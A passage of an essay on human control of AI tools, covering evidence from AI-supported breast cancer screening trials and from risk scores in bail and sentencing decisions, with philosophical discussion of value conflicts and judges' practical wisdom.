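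| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings. They recalled 83 more women, but 76 of them had cancer. The number of healthy women recalled was almost the same, at 772 with AI and 765 without.

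Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow too slowly ever to harm the woman, and treating those does harm. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Another 23 were in situ, meaning they had not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, and about half of those were of the most aggressive grade. This is reassuring, but Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that MASAI did not measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses. The higher sensitivity does not show a benefit either, because sensitivity is the number of cancers caught at screening divided by the total found at screening or in the interval afterwards, and it would rise even if the additional cancers were harmless.

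The interval cancers are a better test, because they were found outside screening. The rates correspond to about 82 women with AI support and 93 without. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported reading no worse if they could rule out a rise of more than 20 per cent. They just managed to do so. The ratio of the rate with AI support to the rate without was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, which runs from a fall of about a third to a rise of 18 per cent. The trial therefore shows that AI support is unlikely to have caused many interval cancers, but not that it prevented any.

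Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* lists reasons for caution in applying the trial's results to other countries. The researchers tested one AI system with one type of X-ray machine, in Sweden, with fairly experienced radiologists. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) has started a larger trial, EDITH, and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

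### What the second reader was for

On average, radiologists read each examination 1.15 times in the AI-supported group and 2.07 times in the other group. Someone who measured human control by the number of readings would say that the Swedish service gave up almost half of it for efficiency.

That would be a poor description, because hardly any woman values a second reading except as a way to improve accuracy by catching what the first radiologist missed. A woman who wants a doctor to answer for the decision whether to recall her needs one doctor who has looked at her images, and MASAI kept that doctor. It removed the second reading mostly where the AI rated cancer unlikely, and kept it for the tenth of examinations with the highest risk.

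In a 2019 report for the Nuffield Foundation, Jess Whittlestone and colleagues sorted conflicts between values into three kinds. In a true dilemma, the values conflict by their nature. In a dilemma in practice, they conflict only because of current technology, money or organisation. In a false dilemma, a further option already exists that would serve both. Before MASAI, the conflict between saving labour and keeping enough human checks was largely a dilemma in practice, because nobody had a reliable way of telling which examinations needed a second reading. It looked like a true dilemma if "enough" meant two readings for everybody.

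### A duty to innovate

Jeroen van den Hoven, Gert-Jan Lokhorst and Ibo van de Poel argue in *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload* (2012) that if people can remove a conflict between two duties by changing their circumstances, they may have a duty to do so. Someone is morally overloaded when she has several duties and cannot meet them all. Even if she chooses well, the duty she fails to meet leaves a moral residue, such as a debt to the person she let down. Van den Hoven and his colleagues build on the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus's principle that people should arrange their lives and institutions to minimize such conflicts. New technology is one way to do this, so engineers sometimes ought to develop it.

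Suppose a screening service owes women both a prompt result and a doctor's attention to their images, but has too few radiologists to provide both. If it lets the queue grow, it wrongs the women who wait. Apologising to them every year will sound insincere if the service never looks for a way to shorten the queue. Both duties give it a reason to look, so it doesn't need to know which is more important.

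A service could also reduce its conflicts by promising less. If it invited half as many women, it would have no queue and no residue, and Marcus's principle, taken literally, seems to recommend this. Van den Hoven and his colleagues can avoid that result because they want people to become able to meet more of their duties, rather than to have fewer duties.

Cost is a harder problem, because a health service cannot spend the same money on an AI trial and on training radiologists, and the trial may fail. The duty to innovate then competes with other duties, and the service must again compare values that share no common unit. Innovation also comes too late for a woman whose mammogram is waiting to be read today, and a radiologist with a full list cannot fulfil the duty for her. That duty falls mainly on health ministries, hospitals and manufacturers.

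Redesign may also leave a smaller conflict in place of the old one. In the 1970s, the Dutch government planned to close off the Eastern Scheldt, a tidal estuary, with a dam. The dam would have protected the land from floods but destroyed the estuary's tidal wildlife and its shellfish trade. Engineers instead built a barrier with gates that close only in storms. Few people would exchange the barrier for the dam, but it cost far more, and the sandbanks behind it have been eroding ever since because the weakened tides no longer rebuild them.

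A redesign like this moves the Pareto front, but people still have to choose a point on the new one. After MASAI, the obvious next saving is to stop having radiologists read the low-risk mammograms. In the AI-supported group, about 70 per cent of examinations, or roughly 37,000, scored 7 or less. Skipping them all would have cut the number of readings from about 61,000 to 24,000. That saving would appeal to a service short of radiologists, but each reading removed was the only time a doctor looked at that woman's images.

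### What "a doctor must be in control" could mean

A hospital that wants to skip those readings may say that a doctor will still be in control. Whether this is true depends on how the hospital makes the vague norm of human control precise. Henry Richardson proposed in 1990 that people can often resolve conflicts between norms by making them more precise, without weighing them against each other. In this process, which he calls specification, they add details about who must do what, when, by what means and for whom. A teacher who should keep her pupils' confidences and also protect them from harm might specify the first norm as a duty to keep confidences unless a child is in danger. She has made the two norms compatible by thinking about why confidences matter.

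"A doctor must be in control" could become any of these norms:

1. Two doctors read every mammogram.
2. One doctor reads every mammogram and decides whether to recall the woman, while AI decides whether a second doctor reads it too.
3. A doctor reads every mammogram that AI has not classed as low-risk.
4. Doctors choose the AI system, set its threshold and can switch it off, but it decides each case alone.

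Double reading satisfies the first norm. AI-supported reading in MASAI saved labour and kept all the control that the second norm requires, but it gave up much of the control that the first requires. Whether a redesign has removed a conflict therefore depends partly on how people specify the values.

People often specify a norm without saying so. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (2026) compares standard double reading with two uses of AI. In one, the "AI-companion" arrangement, AI replaces one of the first two readers and another radiologist settles disagreements. The study describes decision-making authority as remaining with the radiologist. That is reasonable, but a woman who had expected two doctors to look at her images might think that something had changed.

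The main danger of specification is that it has no obvious stopping point. A hospital could eventually specify the norm as "a doctor signed the contract for the software", which would no longer conflict with efficiency. Richardson rules out the crudest cases by requiring that anyone who satisfies the specified norm also satisfies the original one, at least for the most part. The contract norm fails this test because signing a contract in 2026 does not give a doctor control over how the hospital reads a mammogram in 2028. The fourth norm in the list is harder to exclude, because people do speak of controlling a machine when they can only adjust it and switch it off.

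Hospitals can protect themselves better if they write down what the doctor's control is for before they specify it. A hospital may want a doctor to catch the AI's mistakes, explain the result to the woman, and notice if the system starts to go wrong. The second norm can serve all three purposes. Under the third, doctors could still notice a failing system by checking a sample of the low-risk mammograms, but nobody could tell a woman with an interval cancer what a doctor had seen in her images, because no doctor had looked at them. The fourth norm has this problem for every woman.

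Richardson also says that a specification should fit well with people's other norms, and critics reply that this reintroduces weighing. If a hospital prefers the third norm to the second because it saves 37,000 readings, it has decided that those readings are worth less than the labour. The criticism is right about that choice but less convincing about the step from the first norm to the second, which was based on the second reader's purpose and required no judgement about how much control is worth. Specification works well as long as such reasons are available. When they are not, the hospital should say that women are losing something and defend the loss openly, for example by pointing to shorter waits.

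### AI reading without a radiologist

The defence would be stronger if AI alone read mammograms better than doctors do. Many of the figures on this come from old images, where researchers can compare what AI would have decided with what later happened. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 meta-analysis, describes simulations that Dahlblom published in 2023. In one, the AI cleared about half of the examinations with no human reader.

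*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) compares a Google system with radiologists and other trained readers on 115,973 mammograms from five NHS screening services. The researchers followed the women for 39 months, so they also counted cancers that appeared after screening. The AI alone flagged 54.1 per cent of all these cancers, compared with 43.7 per cent for the first human reader. But it would have recalled slightly more healthy women, about 57 in every 1,000 instead of 48.

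This result is impressive, but it compares AI with one reader, while the service uses two readers and an extra stage for difficult cases. When the researchers then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect patients, they had to reset its threshold because the images differed so much from the earlier ones. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) finds similar variation across studies. The average accuracy of AI alone was about 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the expected range for a new programme was 0.73 to 0.96. The review concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader and not as a replacement for the radiologist.

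In diabetic eye screening, a neighbouring field, AI already works without a specialist. Sánchez describes a trial, in 900 people with diabetes, of a system that looks for damage to the retina. It caught 87.2 per cent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of people without the disease, which met the targets agreed for the US regulator. The fact that something is a medical image therefore does not mean a specialist must read it. How much control a hospital should keep may depend on which staff are available, because a patient who would otherwise get no eye test does not lose a doctor's reading when a machine does it.

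### When doctors overrule the AI

Keeping a doctor in the process does not always make the result more accurate. Warren and colleagues, some of whom work for Google, used the same version of Google's system in place of the second reader on mammograms from 45,602 women, after exclusions, at two London centres. Pairs of human readers settled disagreements between the first reader and the AI, a step called arbitration. At one centre, the pairs also reviewed every proposed recall.

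Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4 per cent of the cancers that later became interval cancers. After arbitration, only 8.8 per cent were still flagged. For cancers found at the next screening, three years later, the share fell from 34.0 to 8.1 per cent. In all, the arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women it had correctly flagged.

The arbitrators also rejected many false alarms, which spared roughly 3,900 healthy women a recall. The researchers could check where the cancer was for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of them the AI had not marked the right place. In those 36 cases, the arbitrators were right to find nothing where the AI had marked, and its correct alarm may have been luck. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that the arbitrators should have deferred to the AI.

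The two studies allow a rough comparison between AI alone and AI with doctors. AI alone caught 54 of every 100 cancers and wrongly recalled 57 of every 1,000 healthy women. With a first reader and arbitration, it caught 49 and wrongly recalled 32. These numbers may not be exactly comparable, because the women were different and the arbitrators knew that no patient depended on their decisions. But neither arrangement is more accurate on both measures. A hospital has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to find another cancer early, and removing the doctors would not resolve this conflict between two kinds of accuracy.

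The comparison also shows that simulations of teamwork can mislead. Cancer detection rose by 17.7 per cent when researchers simulated replacing the second reader in the study of 115,973 mammograms, but it did not rise significantly in Warren and colleagues' study, where real people arbitrated. Arbitration also used up some of the time saved. Readings fell by half but arbitrations rose by 53 per cent, so if each arbitration takes as long as five readings, the work takes 40 per cent less time.

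### Do people and AI work better together?

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI and to worsen them when the AI was better. Many writers have taken this as evidence that human oversight makes good AI systems perform worse.

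MASAI did not test that, because it had no group in which AI decided alone. But the trial, which included over 100,000 women, does show that radiologists can do much better with AI than without it in ordinary practice. Sánchez finds the same in colonoscopy. In one randomised trial, doctors whose screens highlighted possible growths found at least one growth in 54.8 per cent of patients, compared with 40.4 per cent without this help.

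The results for open-ended diagnosis are less encouraging. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those who could not scored 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92. The trial had only six cases and used a model from 2023, so the exact gap is weak evidence about present systems. Sánchez suggests that doctors benefit when they can check the AI's output with little effort. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot in seconds, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same thinking as making one. This explanation is plausible, though nobody has tested it directly.

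Doctors may also approve an AI's suggestion without checking it. In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, even very experienced readers gave the correct rating only 45.5 per cent of the time, compared with 82.3 per cent when it was right. The suggestions were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. A working system would be wrong far less often, but radiologists using it might also be less alert to its errors.

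An AI tool can also mislead readers by failing to mark a cancer. When ten NHS readers looked at cancers that a tool had failed to mark, they caught 71 per cent unaided and 39 per cent with the tool. This matters for MASAI, where radiologists could see a low score before they read the images. Marking suspicious spots only after the first reading was a sensible protection, but hiding the score until then would have been a stronger one. Training may not be enough to prevent such errors. In another trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned worse when an AI tool gave them bad advice, although the trial had no untrained group to show how much the course had helped.

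### Measured trade-offs and the values behind them

These results bear on the trade-off that developers often describe between accuracy and interpretability. The most accurate AI systems may be the hardest to understand, and because understanding is part of human control, control and accuracy seem to conflict. Some philosophers advise hospitals to choose accuracy over explanations in diagnosis, and others would give up some accuracy for explanations when a hospital allocates scarce treatments.

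Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, argues that both sides move too quickly from a property of a model to a value in the world. Let H be the set of all models that developers could train, and let L(h) be the error of a model h on test data. H_A contains the models whose error is within a small margin ε of the best model h*:

H_A = all h in H with L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε

H_C contains the models that meet a further condition, such as being simple enough to interpret. Because H_C is part of H, its best model can't be more accurate than the best model in H. But developers have to give up a noticeable amount of accuracy only if H_A and H_C have no model in common. The two sets often overlap, because many different models can be almost equally accurate, and developers can then choose an interpretable one from H_A.

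Fazelpour's more important claim is that even when they don't overlap, a hospital that accepts a less accurate model may end up with more accurate decisions. Suppose system X flags 90 of every 100 cancers but gives no location, and radiologists, who would otherwise miss these cancers, act on 70 per cent of its correct alarms. System Y flags only 86 but shows clearly what it has found, so they act on 90 per cent. The hospital finds 63 cancers with X and about 77 with Y. Choosing Y therefore improves both accuracy and understanding, although the developers' chart shows it as a trade of accuracy for interpretability.

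The numbers are invented, but Warren and colleagues found a similar pattern. Arbitrators were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87 per cent of the 93 cases where they wrongly overruled it, and the researchers think that a better system with clearer explanations could lead to earlier detection. But Sánchez warns that explanations added after a model has made its prediction may increase doctors' trust without helping them tell correct predictions from wrong ones. System Y is better than X only if radiologists follow its correct alarms more readily than its false ones.

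Fazelpour calls this consideration compositionality, meaning that results depend on how a model combines with the people and procedures around it. Another consideration is validity, or whether the measured quantity represents what people care about. A hospital algorithm in the United States selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Hospitals spend less on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill, so the algorithm overlooked many Black patients. When researchers simulated using a direct measure of illness instead of cost, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The change might well make a model worse at predicting costs, but it would make the selection fairer and identify illness more accurately.

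The argument shows that a chart of two measurements cannot establish a conflict of values, and Fazelpour accepts that a closer look may reveal new conflicts. The argument does little to address the wish of a woman who simply wants a doctor to look at her images. If a future system did better alone than with any doctor on everything the hospital could measure, her wish would conflict with accuracy.

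### Keeping the doctor's control real

The remaining consideration in Fazelpour's account is dynamics, or how people and systems change once they work together. In Poland, 19 experienced doctors performed colonoscopies without AI both before and after their clinics introduced it for routine use. They found growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after. The study covered only three months on each side and had no comparison group, so Sánchez treats it as an early warning. If the effect is real, a hospital could keep a doctor in charge of every recall for years and she could still lose the ability to do the job without AI.

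A hospital can design its screening so that less has to be given up. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) describes the UK's GEMINI study, in which the human readers could not see the AI's opinion. If they decided not to recall a woman and the AI disagreed, two or three senior readers reviewed her images. If she was then recalled, a clinician explained to her that the AI had flagged something. This keeps every human reading and adds another where it may help, but it increases the labour that MASAI reduced.

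Sánchez proposes a less demanding safeguard: hospitals should record how often doctors disagree with AI and regularly test them without it. If a doctor never overrules the system, the system may be excellent or the doctor may have stopped looking, and only the test can distinguish the two. If the Swedish service sent one examination in twenty for double reading without AI, it would lose about 2,400 of the 48,000 readings it had saved. But it could keep comparing results with and without AI to detect a failing system, and its radiologists would still have to find some cancers themselves.

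## Risk scores in bail and sentencing: practical wisdom in place of a formula

Many American courts give judges a risk score to help them decide whether to jail someone before trial, and most leave the final decision to the judge. A judge who jails a man never learns what he would have done if she had released him, whereas a hospital eventually learns which of the women it screened had cancer. The score may predict reoffending better than the judge does, but she may know something about the man that it leaves out, and she may have to consider more than his chance of reoffending.

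### Scores that judges may disregard

Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a fairly simple formula. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Triage Score* that it takes a defendant's age and eight facts about his criminal history. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk that he will miss a court date and another for the risk that he will commit a new crime, and it flags a risk of violence. Each jurisdiction has its own rules for turning the scores into a recommendation to the judge, such as releasing the defendant on his promise to return or setting cash bail, a sum he must pay or borrow to leave jail.

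Risk scores are better than guesses but far from reliable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a review of six pretrial tools whose accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. On the same scale, AI working alone to read mammograms averaged about 0.89. An accuracy of 0.7 means that if we compare one person who will reoffend with one who will not, the tool gives the first person the higher score seven times in ten.

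Courts have accepted risk scores in sentencing partly because judges can depart from them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes two such rulings, *Malenchik* in Indiana (2010) and *Loomis* in Wisconsin (2016). The Indiana court did not specify how much weight scores should get, leaving that to the "sound discernment and discretion of trial judges."

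### Petersen's three responses to a genuine conflict

Petersen (2021), in *Guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges*, uses sentencing scores to ask what people should do when the values in AI guidelines conflict. Suppose a score predicts reoffending more accurately than judges do, but the company that sells it keeps the inputs and weights secret to protect its profits. No open tool is as accurate, so the court cannot have both accuracy and transparency. Some conflicts disappear when people specify the values more closely, since transparency, for instance, might not require the company to tell everybody everything. Petersen calls the conflicts that remain genuine, and he considers three responses to them.

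One response is to rank the values, as some campaigners do when they place human control of weapons above accuracy. Petersen found no detailed ranking for AI. The closest was a European Commission document that seems to place human flourishing, progress and innovation above values such as privacy and transparency, but doesn't rank the values within either group.

Another approach is value monism, the view that the court should choose whichever score produces more well-being. This settles every conflict in theory, but people disagree about what well-being is and whether transparent scores increase it. Some would also insist on transparency even if secrecy made people better off.

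Petersen prefers to accept that some conflicts have no resolution, so choosing the accurate score may be neither better nor worse than choosing the open one. The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress also hold that sometimes neither option is morally preferable. Rosalind Hursthouse, a philosopher who works on virtue, says instead that both may be right. Petersen's main reason is practical. Officials who adopted a ranking or monism would still face conflicts, whereas under his view they would acknowledge the conflict and discuss it with the people affected.

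That disagreement is a good reason not to expect much from the rival theories in a courtroom, but it does not show that any conflict is irresolvable, because some of the people who disagree about well-being may be wrong. Petersen's example also leaves out how accurate the two scores are, and a large enough gain in accuracy could settle the choice, as with the council's tool. The small-improvement test would provide better evidence than disagreement does that two particular scores are unranked.

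Petersen accepts that it is hard to tell which conflicts are irresolvable. Hursthouse says only that people must think very hard before reaching that conclusion. For public policy, Petersen suggests that a society has thought hard enough once scholars, parliament and the people affected have debated the matter. If a choice is still necessary, he would sometimes allow a coin toss, which Hursthouse thinks a virtuous person would never use. But a judge cannot hold such a debate about a single defendant, and he could reasonably object to a coin toss, so she needs reasons that apply to his case.

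### What practical wisdom is

Aristotle called the ability to find such reasons *phronesis*, usually translated as practical wisdom. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he compared ethics with medicine and navigation. A doctor learns general rules but still has to look at the patient. Aristotle thought that young people could be excellent mathematicians but were rarely wise in practical matters, because wisdom requires experience of particular cases. He also described builders on Lesbos who measured curved stones with a strip of lead that bent to fit them. He thought a judge should similarly adapt the law to cases its makers did not foresee.

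David Wiggins developed this idea in his 1970s paper *Deliberation and Practical Reason*. He argued that the difficult part of a decision is often noticing what is at stake, because situations do not come with a list of the concerns they involve. A judge who asks only how likely a defendant is to reoffend may never find out that he looks after a disabled father.

Much like Elizabeth Anderson, Martha Nussbaum stresses in *The Discernment of Perception* (1985) that people have to understand each good in its own terms. She values rules as summaries of good decisions, but thinks people may correct them after looking closely at a new case. She also thinks emotion and imagination help people notice what matters.

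On this account, a judge justifies her verdict by citing the facts of the case and why they matter, much as a doctor justifies stopping a drug by citing a patient's kidney function. Neither needs a common unit. Unlike specification, this approach can leave the norm unchanged and focus on the case. It can't rank options that really are unranked, but options often seem unranked only because nobody has looked at them closely enough, and then practical wisdom can help.

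### One bail decision

Suppose police arrest Owen, who is 22, for stealing power tools from a van. His risk score is 5 out of 6, and the county's rules recommend cash bail of $5,000. He can't pay, so he would spend seven weeks in jail before trial. Of every 100 people released with this score, 30 are arrested for something else before trial. The law allows the judge to consider public safety, whether Owen will come to court, and what jail would do to him and his family.

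The judge starts by checking what the score already includes. It counts Owen's age, an earlier theft conviction and two missed court dates, so she would be counting these facts twice if she treated them as additional reasons to jail him. But the score does not include why he missed court. Owen says the letters went to a hostel that had closed, and the hostel's records confirm it. He now lives with his sister, who has come to the hearing. The van's owner lives on the same street and says Owen shouted at him. The judge asks what he shouted and learns it was an insult, not a threat.

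She then considers what each value requires here. No court has convicted Owen of this theft, so the state has no right to punish him for it yet. He would also lose his job at a bakery if he spent seven weeks in jail. The main danger to the public is that he will steal again. That would be a real harm, since a plumber without tools can't work, but it is easier to put right than an injury. The score is good evidence about people like Owen, but 70 in every 100 of them would not be arrested again.

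She releases him on condition that he keeps away from the van's owner, reports once a week and gives the court a telephone number for reminders. Like the redesign of breast screening, these conditions reduce what she has to give up. Her written reasons are that Owen missed court because the letters never reached him, that the likely harm is another theft, and that jail would make him lose his job before anyone had proved the case. She adds that she would have decided differently if he had threatened the owner or ignored letters that reached him.

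Because of this last statement, if another defendant has the same score and history but did receive his letters, she has to treat him differently from Owen or explain why not. Her reasons therefore apply beyond this case, although they don't establish how many stolen tools are worth a week of liberty.

If Owen had made a vague threat, the judge might not have been able to rank release against jail, even after looking closely. Many bail laws can still help her because they presume that a defendant should go free unless there is good reason to hold him. A judge who finds no such reason should release him, and she can defend that decision to him more easily than a coin toss.

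### What happens when judges override the score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested whether judges who override a risk score do better than the score would have done alone. It examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain. The study counted missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ended as misconduct.

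A lenient judge may see more misconduct simply because she releases more people. To avoid mistaking leniency for lack of skill, the researchers compared each judge with the score at her own release rate:

effect of the judge's discretion = misconduct rate among the people she released − misconduct rate among the people the score would have released

If a judge released 80 of every hundred defendants, the researchers compared those 80 with the 80 whom the score rated safest. Some of the people the score rated safest had been jailed, so nobody knew how they would have behaved if released. But the court's rota assigned judges more or less at random among people arrested at around the same time, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers used the records of these lenient judges to estimate what the jailed people would have done.

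The researchers estimate that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the score. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. The researchers also estimate that 69 per cent of judges did worse than if they had picked people to release at random, although this figure is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. The misconduct rate was 15.9 per cent among people the judges released, and would have been an estimated 14.7 per cent if the judges had released everybody. If both figures are right, the people the judges jailed were on average less risky than the people they released.

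The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the score. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and treated the facts it included in much the same way, but they seem to have made better use of facts the score left out. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though these facts predicted little. They were also more likely to release people with aggravating factors, which predicted a good deal. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug problems and money.

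The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After a hearing for a defendant arrested for a killing or another very violent crime while already awaiting trial, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed. Nussbaum is probably right that emotion helps people notice what matters, but it can evidently also lead them to let one defendant's crime affect how they treat another defendant.

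These results support part of Aristotle's account, since some judges do see which facts matter and most see it poorly. They give less support to his claim about experience, because judges with more years on the bench did no better. Experience may have taught these judges little because they rarely learned how their decisions turned out. A released defendant who got into trouble usually came before a different judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe laboratory studies in which ordinary people predicted reoffending considerably better when they were told immediately whether they had been right.

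The study only partly tests practical wisdom. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn why someone like Owen had missed court. The law also gave them only one aim, to prevent misconduct while releasing most people. A judge who jailed more dangerous defendants less often out of pity for their children would count as unskilled, and under that law she would have been wrong. As Angelova and colleagues point out, sentencing judges may pursue several aims at once, which makes their departures from a score much harder to assess.

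### Evidence from other courts

A randomised trial in Wisconsin had a different result. The court gave the judge the PSA in some cases and withheld it in others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in 1,891 cases the score did not significantly change how often the judge's decisions were mistaken. Decisions based on the score alone would have been worse than the judge's, because it recommended cash bail too often for people who would not have reoffended. But the trial followed only one judge, according to Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). If she was like the best judges in Angelova and colleagues' study, the two results are compatible.

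Much of the evidence against judges comes from New York. In a 2018 study, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime. Most of the crime they measured was failure to appear in court. A model that imitated the judges' usual decisions also did better than the judges, presumably because it applied their habits more consistently. Ashesh Rambachan later analysed 758,027 New York decisions, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, and estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes about risk. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that, in his study, an algorithm clearly improved results when it replaced judges only where they made such mistakes, whereas when it replaced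 every decision, whether results improved depended on what people wanted the bail system to achieve.

In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that judges who most often followed release recommendations freed more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom did. Reoffending rates did not differ between the two groups' defendants. If the defendants were otherwise alike, the stricter judges were jailing more people without making anyone safer, and we don't need a theory of value to see that this is worse.

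### When the evidence depends on the weights

A randomised trial in Utah shows how hard it can be to evaluate a risk score once it changes how many people judges release. Judges set cash bail against the PSA's recommendation in 52.7 per cent of all cases without the score and 46.1 per cent with it. Imai and colleagues found that whether judges decided better with the score depended on how bad cash bail was compared with a crime, and on how much a judge should regret jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble.

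Suppose that, with the score, judges spare seven more people in every hundred from cash bail, and one of the seven commits a crime that bail would have prevented. If setting cash bail is a tenth as bad as a crime, using the score avoids harm equal to 0.7 crimes but adds one crime, so the judges do worse with it. If setting cash bail is a fifth as bad, the harm avoided equals 1.4 crimes, and the judges do better. In the Utah data, too, the case for the score generally became stronger as cash bail was treated as more harmful, though the data were inconclusive for some sets of weights.

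Imai and colleagues also point out that any ordinary risk score predicts what a person will do if released, but not whether bail would change it. Two men may both have a score of 5 because each would commit a theft. Bail might stop one of them, while the other would pay it and steal anyway. The researchers propose a "triage score" that would account for such differences, but they have not built one. Practical wisdom likewise gives judges a reason to ask what jail would achieve for this particular man.

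In sentencing, the same fact can also support opposite conclusions. Young people reoffend more often than older ones, so youth tends to raise a risk score, but many people think it also makes an offender less to blame. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence than his score suggests may be predicting badly or may be taking blame seriously. In Virginia, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges' departures from a sentencing tool varied with the offender's age, marriage and employment, and also with race, with Black offenders receiving longer sentences. Judges can give reasons connected with blame for some of these departures, but nobody could give a good reason for the difference by race. We cannot tell which kind of departure judges are making from the number of overrides alone.

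### Judges who treat like cases differently

If practical wisdom depends on each judge's perception, similar defendants may receive different decisions. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Houston. When they matched similar cases, the same magistrate gave the same ruling 76 per cent of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time. Fairly simple rules could reproduce most of the decisions, but the rules differed between magistrates. Two magistrates disagreed in 94 per cent of cases in which the defendant was 24 or younger.

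A defender of practical wisdom can answer that when release and jail are unranked, two judges may decide differently without either being wrong. That is a fair answer for an occasional hard case, but it does not explain a 94 per cent disagreement about young people, which looks like two opposite policies. The two magistrates could discuss how youth should count and agree on an answer. Until they do, whether a 20-year-old is released or jailed depends on which magistrate is working that day.

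For each Houston magistrate, the decisions in between 2 and 33 per cent of cases fitted none of the simple rules. The researchers read a sample of these files and found that every such decision was explained by an error in the records, charges in another county, or details that the magistrate had mentioned but the data did not contain. This is encouraging, because a wise judge should respond to such facts. It is also a reason to keep a person in the process, as Manchanda and colleagues argue, since a defendant needs someone who can act when the data about him are wrong.

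Judges can also use their discretion unfairly. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, studied 251,917 hearings from 2021 to 2023. When the city's tool recommended releasing people charged with violent felonies, judges released 43 per cent of white defendants without conditions but only 26 per cent of Black defendants. The gap shrank from 17 to 9 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as criminal history. But the tool had already counted criminal history and housing, so judges who weighed them again were making the mistake that Owen's judge avoided. Goh and colleagues could not tell whether judges had looked at the recommendations. In Kentucky, judges who did receive lenient recommendations ignored them more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, according to *Ghosting the Machine*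 (2023).

### Whether anyone can check the judgement

Critics also say that appeals to wisdom are empty. If the right decision is whatever a wise judge would choose, and a wise judge is one who makes right decisions, nobody can show that a judge has decided wrongly.

Published reasons are a partial answer, because other people can test them. An appeal court can ask whether the hostel had really closed, whether the judge overlooked the van's owner, and whether she released a similar man last week. Colleagues can decide the same written case separately and then compare their reasons. These checks can expose factual errors, irrelevant facts, and facts that the judge counted twice, but they can't prove that release was the only right decision.

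However, the reasons judges publish may not be the ones they acted on. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a study of American trademark cases in which federal judges said they applied tests with up to thirteen factors but seemed to use only two. In an experiment on bail, a two-factor rule best described how three-quarters of the judges decided. A judge may sincerely believe that she considered Owen's job and his sister when she decided on his record alone.

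Courts need to compare a judge's reasons with the pattern of her decisions. If she always writes that she has considered the defendant's home life, but it never affects her decisions, her colleagues should ask her about it. Where the law sets a single measurable aim, courts can also use a method like Angelova and colleagues' to see whether overriding the tool helps her meet that aim, though the figures for individual judges are imprecise. Goh and colleagues recommend training judges and regularly telling them how well the tool predicts. Learning what happened to the people they released would probably teach them more.

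### Using wisdom to choose the rules

Owen's hearing might take half an hour. Bail hearings usually last two to five minutes, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), and judges in the Utah trial made the first decision from paper files without a hearing. Each year, New York City's judges made about 84,000 of the decisions that Goh and colleagues studied. A half-hour hearing for each would take 42,000 hours a year.

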